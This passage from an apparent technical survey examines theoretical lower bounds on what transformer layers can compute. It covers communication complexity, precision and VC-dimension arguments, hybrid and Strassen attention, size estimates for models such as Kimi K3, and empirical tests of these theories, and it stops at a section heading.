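Extending Chen and colleagues' lower bound to full attention would have consequences well beyond transformers. Hahn suggested this in 2020, and Chen and colleagues work out the argument. Their argument concerns circuits built from symmetric gates, such as AND, OR, majority and parity gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are ones.

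Chen and colleagues show that a full-attention transformer can simulate any such circuit, using six layers for each level of gates. A size product of about (s/n)² is enough for a circuit with s wires. For a gate with few inputs, one token's heads each fetch one input bit, and the MLP adds the bits up. For a gate with many inputs, several tokens each collect some of the bits, and a head in the next layer combines their partial sums. The remaining layers look up the gate's output for that total.

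A proof that a task needs a size product of at least n^ε in 18 layers of full attention would imply that no three-level circuit of symmetric gates can solve the task with fewer than about n^(1+ε/2) wires. This would be a breakthrough, because complexity theorists have no non-trivial lower bounds even for three-level circuits with a number of wires proportional to n. Proving the conjecture that Match3 is hard for full attention at every depth faces the same barrier.

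The simulation uses different weights at different positions, as the models in these papers allow. If every position had to use the same weights, polynomial lower bounds would follow from a standard theorem in complexity theory. Chen and colleagues consider such bounds uninteresting because they would show only that the model has too few parameters to describe some functions. This form of the barrier starts at 18 layers, so it does not prevent proofs of lower bounds for two or three layers of full attention.

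Known circuit lower bounds do not help either. Threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a threshold, can simulate transformers but need at least about n² wires for one attention layer. The best lower bounds for threshold circuits of fixed depth are only slightly above n wires.

Causal attention avoids the barrier because most tokens cannot attend to the whole input. The proof relies on this restriction when it lets the earlier players forget.

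### Mixed attention and quantum circuits

Several recent language models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine softmax attention with linear attention. Linear attention replaces the exponential of a dot product with the dot product of two transformed vectors. A layer can then keep running totals of its sums over earlier tokens, so it works like a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory.

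In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) extend the lower bound to models that mix softmax and linear attention layers. They prove that a causal model with L − 1 softmax layers, each followed by 2^(3L²) linear layers, cannot solve L-step composition if Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L−2)). For L = 2, the model has one softmax layer and 4,096 linear layers, and the exponent of n is 1/1,024. Three softmax layers alone would be enough to solve the task.

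The proof adds a second kind of message to the communication model. For each linear layer, the players pass one message of Hd(d + 1)p bits from player to player, from the start of the prompt to its end. Even thousands of these messages are small compared with the tables. The theorem does not cover L softmax layers combined with linear ones. Ye and colleagues caution that the task is theoretical and that the practical implications need testing.

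*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower bound to compare causal transformers with quantum circuits. It constructs a variant of L-step composition that quantum circuits of depth proportional to log log n can compute, using gates on one or two qubits followed by a single AND gate. Transformers with a constant number of causal layers need a size product of at least a fixed power of n to compute it.

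Quantum gates cannot copy their inputs freely, so the input contains each position and table several times, and the function is zero if the copies disagree. Arunachalam and colleagues show that a transformer for this function would also solve the original task.

This result concerns a weakness of causal transformers, not of classical computers in general, since an ordinary program can easily check the copies and look up the answer. Arunachalam and colleagues also state that the lower bound does not hold if the transformer may use chain of thought, and that the separation is entirely theoretical.

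### Depth limits depend on width

The lower bounds on depth in this section all assume a limit on the size of the layers. Without one, a single layer is enough, because a head with d = n can gather the whole input in one token, as Sanford and colleagues note. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) omit this limit in their survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* when they write that exact computation in a single pass is impossible "regardless of width" if a chain of dependencies is longer than the number of layers. Shortly before, they cite the correct version, that a model with few layers needs a dimension that grows polynomially with the input length.

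Small models do not always need one layer per link in the chain either, as the k-hop task shows. Nor do they need that many layers in the survey's own example, the top bit of the sum of two n-bit binary numbers, although the survey treats the carry as moving up one position per layer. The carry into the top bit equals the bit that the two numbers share at the highest position below it where they agree. At every position in between, their bits differ, so the carry passes through unchanged.

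In 0111 + 0001, the nearest position below the top bit with equal bits is the lowest one, where both are 1. The carry into the top bit is therefore 1, and the sum is 1000. If each token holds the two bits of one position, a single head can find the right position by giving equal bits a high score and adding a bonus for higher positions. The head needs only a constant embedding dimension and a precision of order log n. If the bits of the two numbers are in separate tokens, one more small layer can pair them first.

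## Lower bounds when precision is unlimited

The communication proofs count bits, so they may show only that the numbers are too short. For example, a layer with two heads, d = 4 and 8-bit numbers cannot decide disjointness on 200 elements. With 20-bit numbers, the argument no longer rules this out, although the tokens attend to one another exactly as before.

One small transformer layer can solve some tasks, such as deciding whether two strings are equal, if its numbers have enough digits. But if the MLP after the attention step is also small, the layer cannot solve function composition or Match3, even when every number has infinitely many digits.

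### What one bit of precision is worth

*Every Bit Counts*, by Chakrabarti and colleagues, measures exactly how much precision a transformer needs. It shows that one head with one-dimensional values can test two strings y and z of 2p − 1 bits for equality at precision p but not at p − 1, given the promise that y ≤ z as binary numbers.

The promise does not weaken the lower bound, because if the inputs (x, x) and (x′, x′) led to the same message, Bob would also accept both (x, x′) and (x′, x), and one of those pairs satisfies the promise. At seven bits of precision, Alice's two numbers together have 14 bits, which is too few for 15-bit strings.

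The matching construction splits the strings between the numerator and the denominator, and it has two versions. The simpler one uses 4-bit numbers to handle 5-bit strings. Its numerator is 7, minus the first three bits of y, plus the first three bits of z. Its denominator is ½, plus the last two bits of y flipped, plus the last two bits of z. For y = 10110, three choices of z give the following:

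| z | Numerator | Denominator | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 7 − 5 + 5 = 7 | ½ + 1 + 2 = 3.5 | 2 |
| 10111 | 7 − 5 + 5 = 7 | ½ + 1 + 3 = 4.5 | below 2 |
| 11010 | 7 − 5 + 6 = 8 | ½ + 1 + 2 = 3.5 | overflow |

The output is 2 only if the strings are equal. In the last row the numerator exceeds 7, the largest value a signed four-bit number can hold. The other version uses padding tokens to keep the sums in range and handles strings two bits longer at the same precision.

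The construction treats numbers too large to represent as infinity. Integer formats usually cap them or wrap them around instead, so the one-bit threshold may not hold exactly on real hardware. Even there, precision limits the length of the strings that a layer can compare without ever erring, and retraining cannot remove that limit. More heads or a larger d reduce the precision needed, because the layer can divide the strings into H(d + 1) parts. For example, 100-bit strings need about 10 bits of precision when H = 2 and d = 4.

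Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained layers of this size. At 32-bit precision they were almost perfect on all string lengths up to 100. At 12 bits, where the theory allows a perfect solution, average accuracy on 100-bit strings was 95 per cent, with large differences between random seeds. Further training at 4 bits raised accuracy on those strings only from 59 to 60 per cent. Rounding a trained model evidently damages the solution it has learned, often at precisions where a perfect solution is still theoretically possible.

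### Shattering

In *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, Kozachinskiy (2024) proved bounds that hold at any precision by replacing the count of bits with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from learning theory. A family of yes/no functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible pattern of answers on those inputs, some function in the family gives that pattern. The VC dimension of the family is the size of the largest set it shatters.

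In 2025, Kozachinskiy and colleagues turned this into a measure of a single function. They divide the n input positions between Alice and Bob and treat Bob's tokens as adjustable parameters. Each setting of Bob's tokens gives a yes/no function of Alice's tokens. The split VC dimension is the largest VC dimension of this family of functions over all divisions of the positions.

The table shows two tasks on two-bit strings. The entry is 1 if the answer is yes.

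| Question | Alice holds | Bob: 00 | Bob: 01 | Bob: 10 | Bob: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the sets share an element? | 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Are the strings equal? | 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the first question, Bob's four strings produce all four patterns of answers, so they shatter Alice's two inputs. The same argument works for sets drawn from n elements. Bob's set meets Alice's one-element set {i} exactly when it contains i, so he can produce any pattern of answers on her n one-element sets, and the split VC dimension is at least n.

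For equality, Bob's string cannot equal two different strings at once, so the pattern of two ones never occurs and the VC dimension is 1 however long the strings are. Disjointness and equality both require n bits from a deterministic protocol, but their VC dimensions differ greatly.

### One layer with infinitely many digits

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove a lower bound for a layer that gives its answer at an added token whose content never changes. If such a layer computes f, then the largest of d, H and the number of weights in the final MLP is at least some fixed power of the split VC dimension of f. The proof begins like the communication proof.

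1. Divide the tokens between Alice and Bob so that the VC dimension is as large as possible. Each head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are each a sum of Alice's part, Bob's part and a constant.
2. Instead of sending Alice's parts in p bits each, treat them as H(d + 1) real numbers, and Bob's as H(d + 1) real parameters. The rest of the computation adds, divides and applies the MLP, which takes some number t of arithmetic operations and comparisons.
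3. Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that such a family cannot be very flexible. With k real parameters and t operations, a standard form of their bound on the VC dimension is 4k(t + 2). Each comparison tests the sign of a polynomial in the parameters, and a limited number of such polynomials can cut the space of parameters into only so many regions.
4. If the layer computes f, this family includes every pattern of answers that Bob's tokens can produce. The split VC dimension of f is therefore at most 4H(d + 1)(t + 2).

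The exponentials do not complicate the argument because each depends only on the fixed query and one party's token, so it is already included in the numbers that Alice and Bob supply.

The final MLP must be limited in size because, as Kozachinskiy explains, one head with infinite precision can pack the entire input into a single number, and a large enough MLP can compute any function of that number. MLPs before the attention step can be any size. The communication proofs instead limit precision and allow a final MLP of any size.

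Allowing unlimited precision makes the bound much weaker. For a layer with 12 heads, d = 64, and a million weights in total in the final MLP and output matrix, k is 780 and t is about two million, so the split VC dimension can be up to roughly 6 billion. The theorem rules out function composition only for domains larger than that, whereas the communication argument with 16-bit numbers already rules it out at 1,218 elements.

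### Composition, Match3 and palindromes

For function composition, if the person in the question is fixed, the reading token is always the same. Alice's only varying token gives g(x), which can be any of m elements. Bob lists the values of f, each either 1 or 2, and the question is whether f(g(x)) = 1. Bob can choose his list to produce any pattern of answers over the m possible values of g(x), so the split VC dimension is at least m. A layer that outputs f(g(x)) needs only one more MLP unit to answer this yes/no question.

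The encoding with odd and even numbers described earlier embeds disjointness on about n/2 elements in Match3, so the split VC dimension of Match3 is at least about n/2. Therefore, no layer can solve either task if d, H and the final MLP all grow more slowly than every fixed power of the input length.

Palindromes behave differently. Kozachinskiy points out that one layer of constant size can recognise them, if precision is unlimited, by computing a number proportional to

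$$(a_1-b_1)+\frac{a_2-b_2}{10}+\frac{a_3-b_3}{100}+\cdots$$

where a₁, a₂, … are the bits read from the front and b₁, b₂, … the bits read from the back. For 0110 the sum is 0, and for 0100 it is 0.1. The sum is zero only for palindromes, because a later difference is too small to cancel an earlier one, and a tiny MLP can test for zero. The number needs about as many digits as there are pairs of bits. Recognising palindromes is a form of equality, so the communication bound is correct here, but it really is a bound on digits.

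### Strassen attention

The proof for one layer fails if the attention step scores pairs of tokens, since a pair may contain one token of Alice's and one of Bob's, and the sums then no longer separate into her part and his. Strassen attention, which solves Match3 in one layer, exploits this. Each token has three vectors f, g and h in place of a query and a key, and token i's output is

$$a_i=\sum_{j,k}\alpha_{ijk}\,(v_j\odot v_k),\qquad \alpha_{ijk}\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{f_i\cdot g_j+g_j\cdot h_k+h_k\cdot f_i}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

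where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and the weights for each i add up to one.

Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the denominator for token i is the sum of X_ij Y_jk Z_ki over all j and k, where X, Y and Z are the n × n matrices of exponentials of f·g, g·h and h·f. This sum is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix product XYZ. Each coordinate of the numerator is the same diagonal entry, but with the entries of Y multiplied by the matching coordinate of v_j ⊙ v_k. The output can therefore be computed with a few matrix multiplications per coordinate, without computing n³ separate scores.

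One such layer solves function composition. Suppose the prompt lists g at positions 1 to m, f at positions m + 1 to 2m, and then x. Using six coordinates each for f, g and h, the score of a pair (j, k) at the last token can be made proportional to

$$-(x-j)^2-\bigl(\text{number at position } j-(k-m)\bigr)^2.$$

This is zero only if j is the position that lists g(x) and k is the position that lists f(g(x)). For example, if x = 2 and g(2) = 5, the best pair is j = 2 and k = m + 5. The head returns the number stored at k, which is the answer.

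Kozachinskiy and colleagues also introduce a harder task, the composition of two relations. The input holds two yes/no tables A and B over √n items, and the output at the token for the pair (i, j) must indicate whether some item k has both A(i, k) and B(k, j). For example, if both tables record co-authorship, the task is to determine whether two researchers share a co-author. Computing even one output requires solving disjointness on √n − 1 elements, so one small standard layer can't do the task, whereas one constant-size Strassen layer can. A second standard layer is enough for function composition, but composing relations has no apparent solution with any fixed number of small standard layers.

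In training experiments on composition, with 25 to 30 function values, one head and d = 16, Strassen and third-order attention learned well, and Strassen attention trained faster and more stably. Standard attention did worse. As with Match3, the inputs were too short for the theory to predict that gap.

### Where the index stands in the input

The theorem assumes a reading token that never changes. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) examine how much this assumption matters. The input is a string of n bits and an index i, and the output is the i-th bit. The index comes either first, with the answer read at an end marker, or last, with the answer read at the index token. The table gives the smallest number of layers that suffices if the number of parameters grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. A state-space model, such as Mamba, is a recurrent network whose memory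 changes by a linear rule at each token.

| Architecture | Index first | Index last |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, full or causal | 2 | 1 |
| Linear attention, full | 2 | 2 |
| Linear attention, causal | 2 | no fixed number |
| State-space model | 2 | no fixed number |
| Recurrent network | 1 | no fixed number |

When the index comes first, a recurrent network keeps i in memory, compares it with each position as it reads, and stores the bit when they match. One attention layer fails because its sums at the end marker separate into a part that depends on i and a part that depends on the bits, so the VC argument applies. A state-space model fails for a similar reason. Its final memory is A·u + b, where u depends only on i, and the matrix A and the vector b depend only on the bits. A and b together have d² + d parameters, too few to shatter n indices.

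All these models succeed with two layers. The first layer sends the index to every token. The token at position i then keeps its bit while the others erase theirs, and the second layer collects the remaining bit.

Softmax attention has the advantage when the index comes last, because the last token's query, which contains i, is compared with every earlier token. In causal recurrent and linear-attention models, the earlier tokens never see the index, and the last token receives only a short summary of them, which is the recurrent network's memory or linear attention's d² + d running totals. A single real number could store all n bits, but the last token would have to extract any one of them in a small number of operations, and by the VC bound no such procedure works for every index.

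Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia define a layer's causal complexity as the length of the summary plus the number of operations needed to finish the layer. Extra layers do not help, because the summaries in every layer are independent of the index and the last token receives one from each. This gives lower bounds for any fixed number of layers at infinite precision. The bounds do not cover causal softmax attention, because its sums over earlier tokens depend on the query in a way that no short summary can capture in advance.

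Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, also solve indexing with one softmax layer. They give position j the score 4γkj − 2γj² when the index is k, where γ is a large constant. For k = 3 and γ = 1, positions 1 to 5 score 10, 16, 18, 16 and 10, so position 3 scores highest. They note that this may seem to contradict the 2025 impossibility theorem, whose proof for composition uses the same indexing function. The results are compatible because the impossibility holds when the layer must answer at a blank token added after the input, while here it answers at the token that holds k.

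The layout matters just as much when each entry has an explicit key. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)* (Strobl, Angluin and Frank, 2025) compares five layouts for prompts that list the values of a function on m elements and end with the element to look up.

| How the prompt lists the function | One small layer |
|---|---|
| Values only, in order | succeeds |
| Key and value in one token, keys in order | succeeds |
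| Key and value in one token, keys shuffled | succeeds |
| Key and value in neighbouring tokens, keys in order | succeeds |
| Key and value in neighbouring tokens, keys shuffled | fails |

The four successes need one head, d = 4 and a precision of order log m. In the fourth layout, the layer can ignore the key tokens because a value's position determines its key. Shuffling removes this information and leaves the lookup in adjacent tokens that Hampe and colleagues proved hard for one small layer.

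Unlimited precision does not remove the lower bound for the shuffled layout either. Suppose the query always asks for the same element, Alice's keys determine which of the m values belongs to it, and Bob chooses the values. Bob can produce any pattern over the m places, so the split VC dimension is at least m. In Strobl and colleagues' training runs, small one-layer models learned the first four layouts, though the embedding dimension they needed varied, and struggled with the fifth even for small m. Two-layer models did better.

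Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia trained 23 combinations of architecture, depth and index position on strings of 8 to 64 bits, with five random seeds each. A run counted as a success only if it reached perfect accuracy on 2,000 held-out examples. Where the theory gives a small solution, 158 of 160 runs succeeded. Where it gives none, the number of successes out of 75 fell with length:

| Bits in the string | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
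|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs out of 75 | 70 | 51 | 13 | 0 |

The results agree strikingly well with the theory, but the bounds do not predict failure at 64 bits. The recurrent networks had a memory of 16 numbers, which at 32 bits each is eight times what the string requires. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia also chose one method of encoding positions after comparing several, and report that it gave the strongest agreement with their theory. Some of the failing runs still did better than chance.

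### Many layers over the real numbers

In July 2026, lower bounds for softmax transformers with several layers and infinite precision were still an open problem, even with causal attention. The one-layer method does not extend to several layers, for the same reason that the two-party simulation does not. In September, Dooley and colleagues proved the first limits. For a fixed architecture with any number of layers, the VC dimension of the family obtained by varying the weights is at most of order n⁴. For a trained transformer, whose weights are fixed, the split VC dimension is at most of order n⁶. Both bounds hold for full and causal attention and cover transformers with layer normalisation.

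The proof counts pieces of a geometric set.

1. Each unit in the MLPs is either on or off. Treating every on/off pattern as a separate case leaves only smooth functions.
2. New variables and equations replace the divisions and square roots, until only polynomials and exponentials of linear expressions remain. There is one exponential for each pair of tokens in every head and layer, so their number is of order n².
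3. A theorem of Khovanskii bounds the number of separate pieces that the solutions of such a system can form. With q exponentials, the logarithm of that number is of order q² if the system is not too large otherwise, which gives n⁴.
4. A theorem of Karpinski and Macintyre turns the count of pieces into a bound on the VC dimension.

For the split VC dimension, some input tokens are treated as parameters. If there are K of them, the number of exponentials grows by a factor of K and the bound becomes n⁴K², which is at most n⁶.

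The large powers of n come from the exponentials. Hard attention, in which a token attends only to its highest-scoring tokens, has no exponentials. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) proves that the VC dimension of such a model with W parameters and L layers is at most of order WL log(nW), which grows only logarithmically with the input length n. Once the ranking of the scores and the on/off pattern of the MLP units are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights. It is unclear whether softmax attention is really so much more flexible or the proof for softmax is just less precise.

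### What the many-layer bounds exclude

One consequence is that a transformer cannot read the binary digits of a stored real number much beyond position n⁴. Suppose the first token holds a number between 0 and 1, and the transformer must output its b-th binary digit. That digit is 1 on 2^(b−1) separate intervals. The third digit, for instance, is 1 from 1/8 to 2/8, 3/8 to 4/8, 5/8 to 6/8 and 7/8 to 1. But the set of numbers for which a fixed transformer outputs 1 has at most 2^(O(n⁴)) pieces, so b can be at most O(n⁴), even if b is built into the weights.

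A transformer with infinite precision can still recognise a language that no computer program can decide. Dooley and colleagues construct one that compares the proportion of ones in the input with a weight equal to Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. A single weight may contain any number, but the transformer is limited in how much of a number it can use.

A symmetric function's value depends only on how often each symbol occurs. With six symbols and n tokens, there are (n + 5)(n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/120 possible combinations of counts, or about 97 million for n = 100. The value can be yes or no for each combination independently, so the family of all symmetric functions has a VC dimension of order n⁵. This exceeds n⁴ for long inputs, so some symmetric functions must also be out of reach. The argument does not identify one, and these functions may not even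 be computable.

Dooley and colleagues state this result for position codes that may vary freely with the input length, but their proof assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows. Position codes chosen to suit the function add a number of parameters proportional to n. The same calculation then seems to give n⁶, in which case the argument needs eight symbols. The distinction matters because Dooley and colleagues use position codes chosen this way to compute any symmetric function over two symbols with a single set of weights.

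The theorems cover addition, multiplication, division, exponentials, square roots and ReLU units, but not rounding, which real hardware performs at every step. A transformer that could exploit rounding might extract digits despite these bounds. Dooley and colleagues think that trained models do not do this, since people routinely reduce the precision of language models after training without catastrophic losses.

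### Why a fixed alphabet escapes the bound

The digit-reading task is explicit, but the number of values its input token can take grows with n. For a yes/no task over a fixed alphabet, the split VC dimension cannot exceed n times the base-2 logarithm of the alphabet's size. This is because shattering V inputs requires at least 2^V different settings of Bob's tokens, and he has no more settings than there are strings of length n. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 15,600. The bound for trained transformers is of order n⁶, or 10¹⁸ at this length before any constant, which is far above what any task over a fixed alphabet can reach.

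A sharper theorem would not help much. The small one-layer transformer that solves indexing already has a split VC dimension of at least n − 1, so the theorem's bound can never fall below that, and a task over two symbols has a split VC dimension of at most n. This leaves almost no room to use split VC dimension to show that a two-symbol task is too hard for several layers. For full attention, a strong enough lower bound proved by any method would also imply the breakthrough in circuit complexity that Chen and colleagues describe.

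## What the bounds say about the size of real models

Each layer of the largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, has 96 attention heads of dimension 128. So does each layer of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. With 16-bit numbers, one layer of either model delivers 196,608 bits to a token. The longest possible input grew from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to 1,048,576 in Kimi K3.

GPT-3's longest input contained about 32,000 bits, and a single layer could carry six times that many to one token, so no bound based on counting bits could rule out anything for such a layer. Kimi K3's longest input contains about 18 million bits, 92 times what one of its layers can carry to one token. The one-layer bounds therefore limit its individual layers, but not the whole model, because a second small layer is enough for most of the tasks concerned.

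### One layer of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a reasonable test case because its weights are public and its successor, K3.1 Pro, is close to the state of the art. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further without repeating the pretraining, so the two models should have the same dimensions.

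Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, of which 24 use softmax attention and 69 use linear attention. The head dimension comes from a proposed software fix for the linear layers, Hugging Face's *Fix A_log loading via checkpoint-side slice instead of resizing the model parameter*, and this calculation assumes that the softmax layers share it. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes the configuration file, which sets the vocabulary at 163,840 tokens and exempts attention from the model's 4-bit quantisation. Unquantised layers usually use a 16-bit format.

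Including the denominators, H(d + 1)p is 198,144 bits. The matrix that follows the heads maps their 12,288 outputs to a vector of 7,168 coordinates, so a sharper count would give 117,760 bits. The larger count is safer for showing that a layer fails. The last column of the table is safer still, because it triples the bits per number to allow for rounding the partial sums.

| Task | Bits that one layer must deliver | Shortest input on which the layer must fail | The same with triple the bits |
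|---|---|---|---|
| Composition on m elements | m log₂ m | 28,701 tokens | about 78,000 tokens |
| Induction heads with three symbols | (n − 1)/2 | 396,291 tokens | longer than the context |
| Match3 | (n − 1)/2 | none within the vocabulary | none within the vocabulary |
| Most frequent element | almost min(V, n) | none within the vocabulary | none within the vocabulary |

In the last two rows, the vocabulary size limits how many bits the hard inputs can encode. The hard inputs for Match3 need about as many different numbers as there are tokens, so with one token per number they can encode at most about 82,000 bits. For most frequent element, the limit is about 163,800 bits, which is below 198,144 but above the sharper count of 117,760, so the comparison is inconclusive.

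The lower bound applies to the size product, which is 196,608 for Kimi K3. This is slightly larger than the model's vocabulary, even though the vocabulary is 1,280 times the head dimension.

Composition gives the clearest limit. If both functions are random and every token of the vocabulary serves as an element, the prompt is 327,681 tokens long, less than a third of the context length. Writing down the outer function takes 2.8 million bits, 14 times what the layer delivers. By Fano's inequality, the layer gives a wrong answer on at least 90 per cent of such prompts, and would still do so on at least 74 per cent if it delivered three times as many bits. Kimi K3, which has 24 softmax layers, must therefore use at least two layers for this task.

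### Prompts longer than any computer could store

The multi-layer theorem of Chen and colleagues excludes L causal layers if Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)). Solving for n gives the shortest prompt at which it applies:

$$n^*=(Hdp)^{2^{4L}}$$

For one layer and a size product of 100,000 bits, the bound applies only to prompts of at least 10⁸⁰ tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. For Kimi K3's size product, the required length is about 10⁸⁵ tokens with one layer and 10^1,355 with two. With 24 layers, the number of tokens has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. The sharper two-layer bound needs a prompt of order (Hdp)⁶ tokens, which is still about 10³² for Kimi K3.

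For one layer, almost all of this is slack in the proof, since the direct argument already rules out a Kimi K3 layer at 28,701 tokens. For several layers, nobody knows how much of it is slack.

In August 2026, Kurtulush's *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* made the same calculation for three models with 28 to 64 layers and got shortest prompts of between 10^(10^34) and 10^(10^78) tokens. Kurtulush had registered hypotheses based on the theorem before most of the experiments, but later treated the theorem only as a conceptual motivation.

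The experiments compared direct answers with chain of thought on five standard benchmarks, using 800 questions from each, or all 164 for the programming test HumanEval. When answering directly, the models could write at most 32 tokens, or 64 for the mathematics benchmark MATH and 256 for HumanEval. With chain of thought, they could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first direct and then with reasoning. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems.

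| Model | Layers | Hdp | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 57,344 | 23 → 91 | 17 → 84 | 74 → 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 65,536 | 14 → 74 | 5 → 63 | 52 → 61 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 81,920 | 40 → 94 | 32 → 87 | 62 → 85 |

Reasoning added between 0 and 4.6 percentage points on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, although Kurtulush had predicted it would do harm there. The large drop for the smallest model on HumanEval remains unexplained.

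When Qwen-2.5-32B answered MATH problems directly, its accuracy fell from 46 per cent on one-step problems to 15 per cent on those with seven or more steps. With reasoning, it fell only from 88 to 83 per cent. Memorised answers probably do not explain the benefit of reasoning on GSM8K, because the benefit was about as large on a version of the benchmark with new names and numbers.

Bandwidth cannot be the bottleneck here, although Kurtulush calls chain of thought a "bandwidth bypass". The prompts have at most about 1,000 tokens, or about 17,000 bits, while one layer of the smallest model delivers 57,344 bits. In the theorem's model of computation, a single layer could carry the whole problem to the last token, and its MLP, which has unlimited computing power, could solve it. The gains from chain of thought must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the limited computation in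 a real MLP or the way these models were trained. Kurtulush accepts that the results are consistent with extra computation of any kind being helpful.

The size product does not predict the ranking of the models either. Llama-3.1-8B has the middle size product but the lowest direct scores on both mathematics benchmarks. Kurtulush suggests that it delivers fewer bits than its nominal size product because several of its heads share keys and values. But heads in the two Qwen models also share keys and values, and each head still computes its own attention weights and output.

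### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

A broader comparison appeared in October 2026. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, took seven general theories of what transformers can do, worked out which of 19 tasks each theory classifies as easy or hard, and checked the predictions in three ways:

- They trained causal transformers with four layers, four heads and a model dimension of 256 on inputs of size 8 to 256, using up to 65,536 examples.
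- They trained models on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and position encoding for each task.
- They gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning turned off, on sizes up to 128.

A task counted as easy if some model scored at least 90 per cent at the largest size, on a scale where guessing gives 0.

Two of the theories concern communication. Massively parallel computation classifies a task as easy if the machines can solve it in a constant number of rounds. The theory of "bounded attention prefix oracles", which Schnabel and colleagues proposed in 2025, concerns the bandwidth from the beginning of the input to its end.

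The bandwidth theory divides the input into an earlier and a later part. A task is easy if the answer can be computed from the later part, a summary of the earlier part in a bits, and b tokens from the earlier part, which are selected by an attention function that sees the later part. The same constants a and b must work for every cut and every input length.

Looking up the token at a given position is easy, because the attention function selects that token. Parity is easy too, because a one-bit summary is enough. Deciding whether more than half of the bits are ones is hard, because the summary of the earlier part must include a count, which takes about log₂ n bits. Deciding whether the two halves of a string are equal takes one bit and one token, since the attention function can select a token that fails to match. The theory does not account for depth, although the equality task is hard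 for one small layer and easy for two.

The table shows how many predictions of each theory agreed with the experiments, in total and separately for the predictions "easy" and "hard".

| Test | Parallel computation | "easy" | "hard" | Bandwidth | "easy" | "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sizes as in training | 10 of 19 | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 | 12 of 19 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| Longer inputs | 8 of 16 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
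| Pretrained models | 4 of 17 | 2 of 15 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 2 of 11 | 6 of 6 |

These totals are poor. Predicting that every task is hard would match 11 of 19, 10 of 16 and 15 of 17 outcomes, beating the parallel-computation theory in all three tests and the bandwidth theory in two. The best of the seven on small trained models was C-RASP, a programming language for transformers in which information passes between tokens only through counts of earlier tokens. It matched 16, 13 and 12 outcomes, but it wrongly classifies the induction heads task as hard because it has no content-based attention.

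Predictions that a task is hard did better than predictions that a task is easy, for several reasons. A prediction that a task is easy usually rests on a transformer built by hand, and training may never find those weights. In some theories, a task also counts as easy merely because the theory cannot rule it out. The two communication theories allow unlimited computation at each token, so they don't predict difficulty on tasks that need little communication but a lot of computation.

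A theory can correctly predict that a task is hard but give the wrong explanation. Four of the theories classify parity as hard, and the trained models did fail on it. But they failed even on eight-bit inputs, of which there are only 256, and after training on 65,536 examples their accuracy on the training data was between 50 and 59 per cent. A theory about large n can't explain that failure. The only one of the four that concerns training links the failure to sensitivity. Flipping any bit changes the parity, and gradient descent has difficulty finding solutions for functions with this property.

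The bandwidth theory was most clearly wrong about the majority task, which small transformers learned and extended to longer inputs. The theory's requirement of constant bandwidth is too strict, since a count up to 256 takes nine bits and fits in a single 16-bit number. The size product of a small transformer may grow with log n, which leaves room for such counts.

### Why the comparison does not test the size bounds

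Altabaa and colleagues leave out theorems about particular tasks, including those of Sanford and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, because they want theories that make a prediction for any task. For example, a proof about Match3 can't be used to make predictions about a task involving brackets.

The experiments could hardly have tested these theorems. A layer with four heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers delivers 4,096 bits, 16 times the length of a 256-bit string. For the tasks on strings of bits, the size bounds rule out nothing at any size in the study, so all the failures there have other causes. Models also often failed far inside the limits in the counting and indexing experiments in earlier sections.

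What a model learns depends heavily on the details of its training. The four-layer models in the comparison learned to follow two pointers in a row only on inputs of size 8, and never learned to follow three. Sanford and colleagues had trained four-layer models that followed up to four pointers on sequences of 100 tokens. The architectures are nearly the same, so the difference probably lies in the training data and the feedback. Feedback did matter in another task, deciding whether a graph contains a given edge. Small models failed at it when trained only on the final answer, but succeeded when Altabaa and colleagues also trained them on every edge.

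Pretrained models were worse than small specialised ones on some easy tasks. Without reasoning, they solved only two kinds of task at size 128: checking whether all symbols are the same or any is special, and finding an edge in a list. They failed at majority and at looking up a position, tasks that a four-layer network learns from scratch. Pretrained models have far larger layers than that network, so a lack of capacity cannot explain these failures.

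### Objections to applying the bounds

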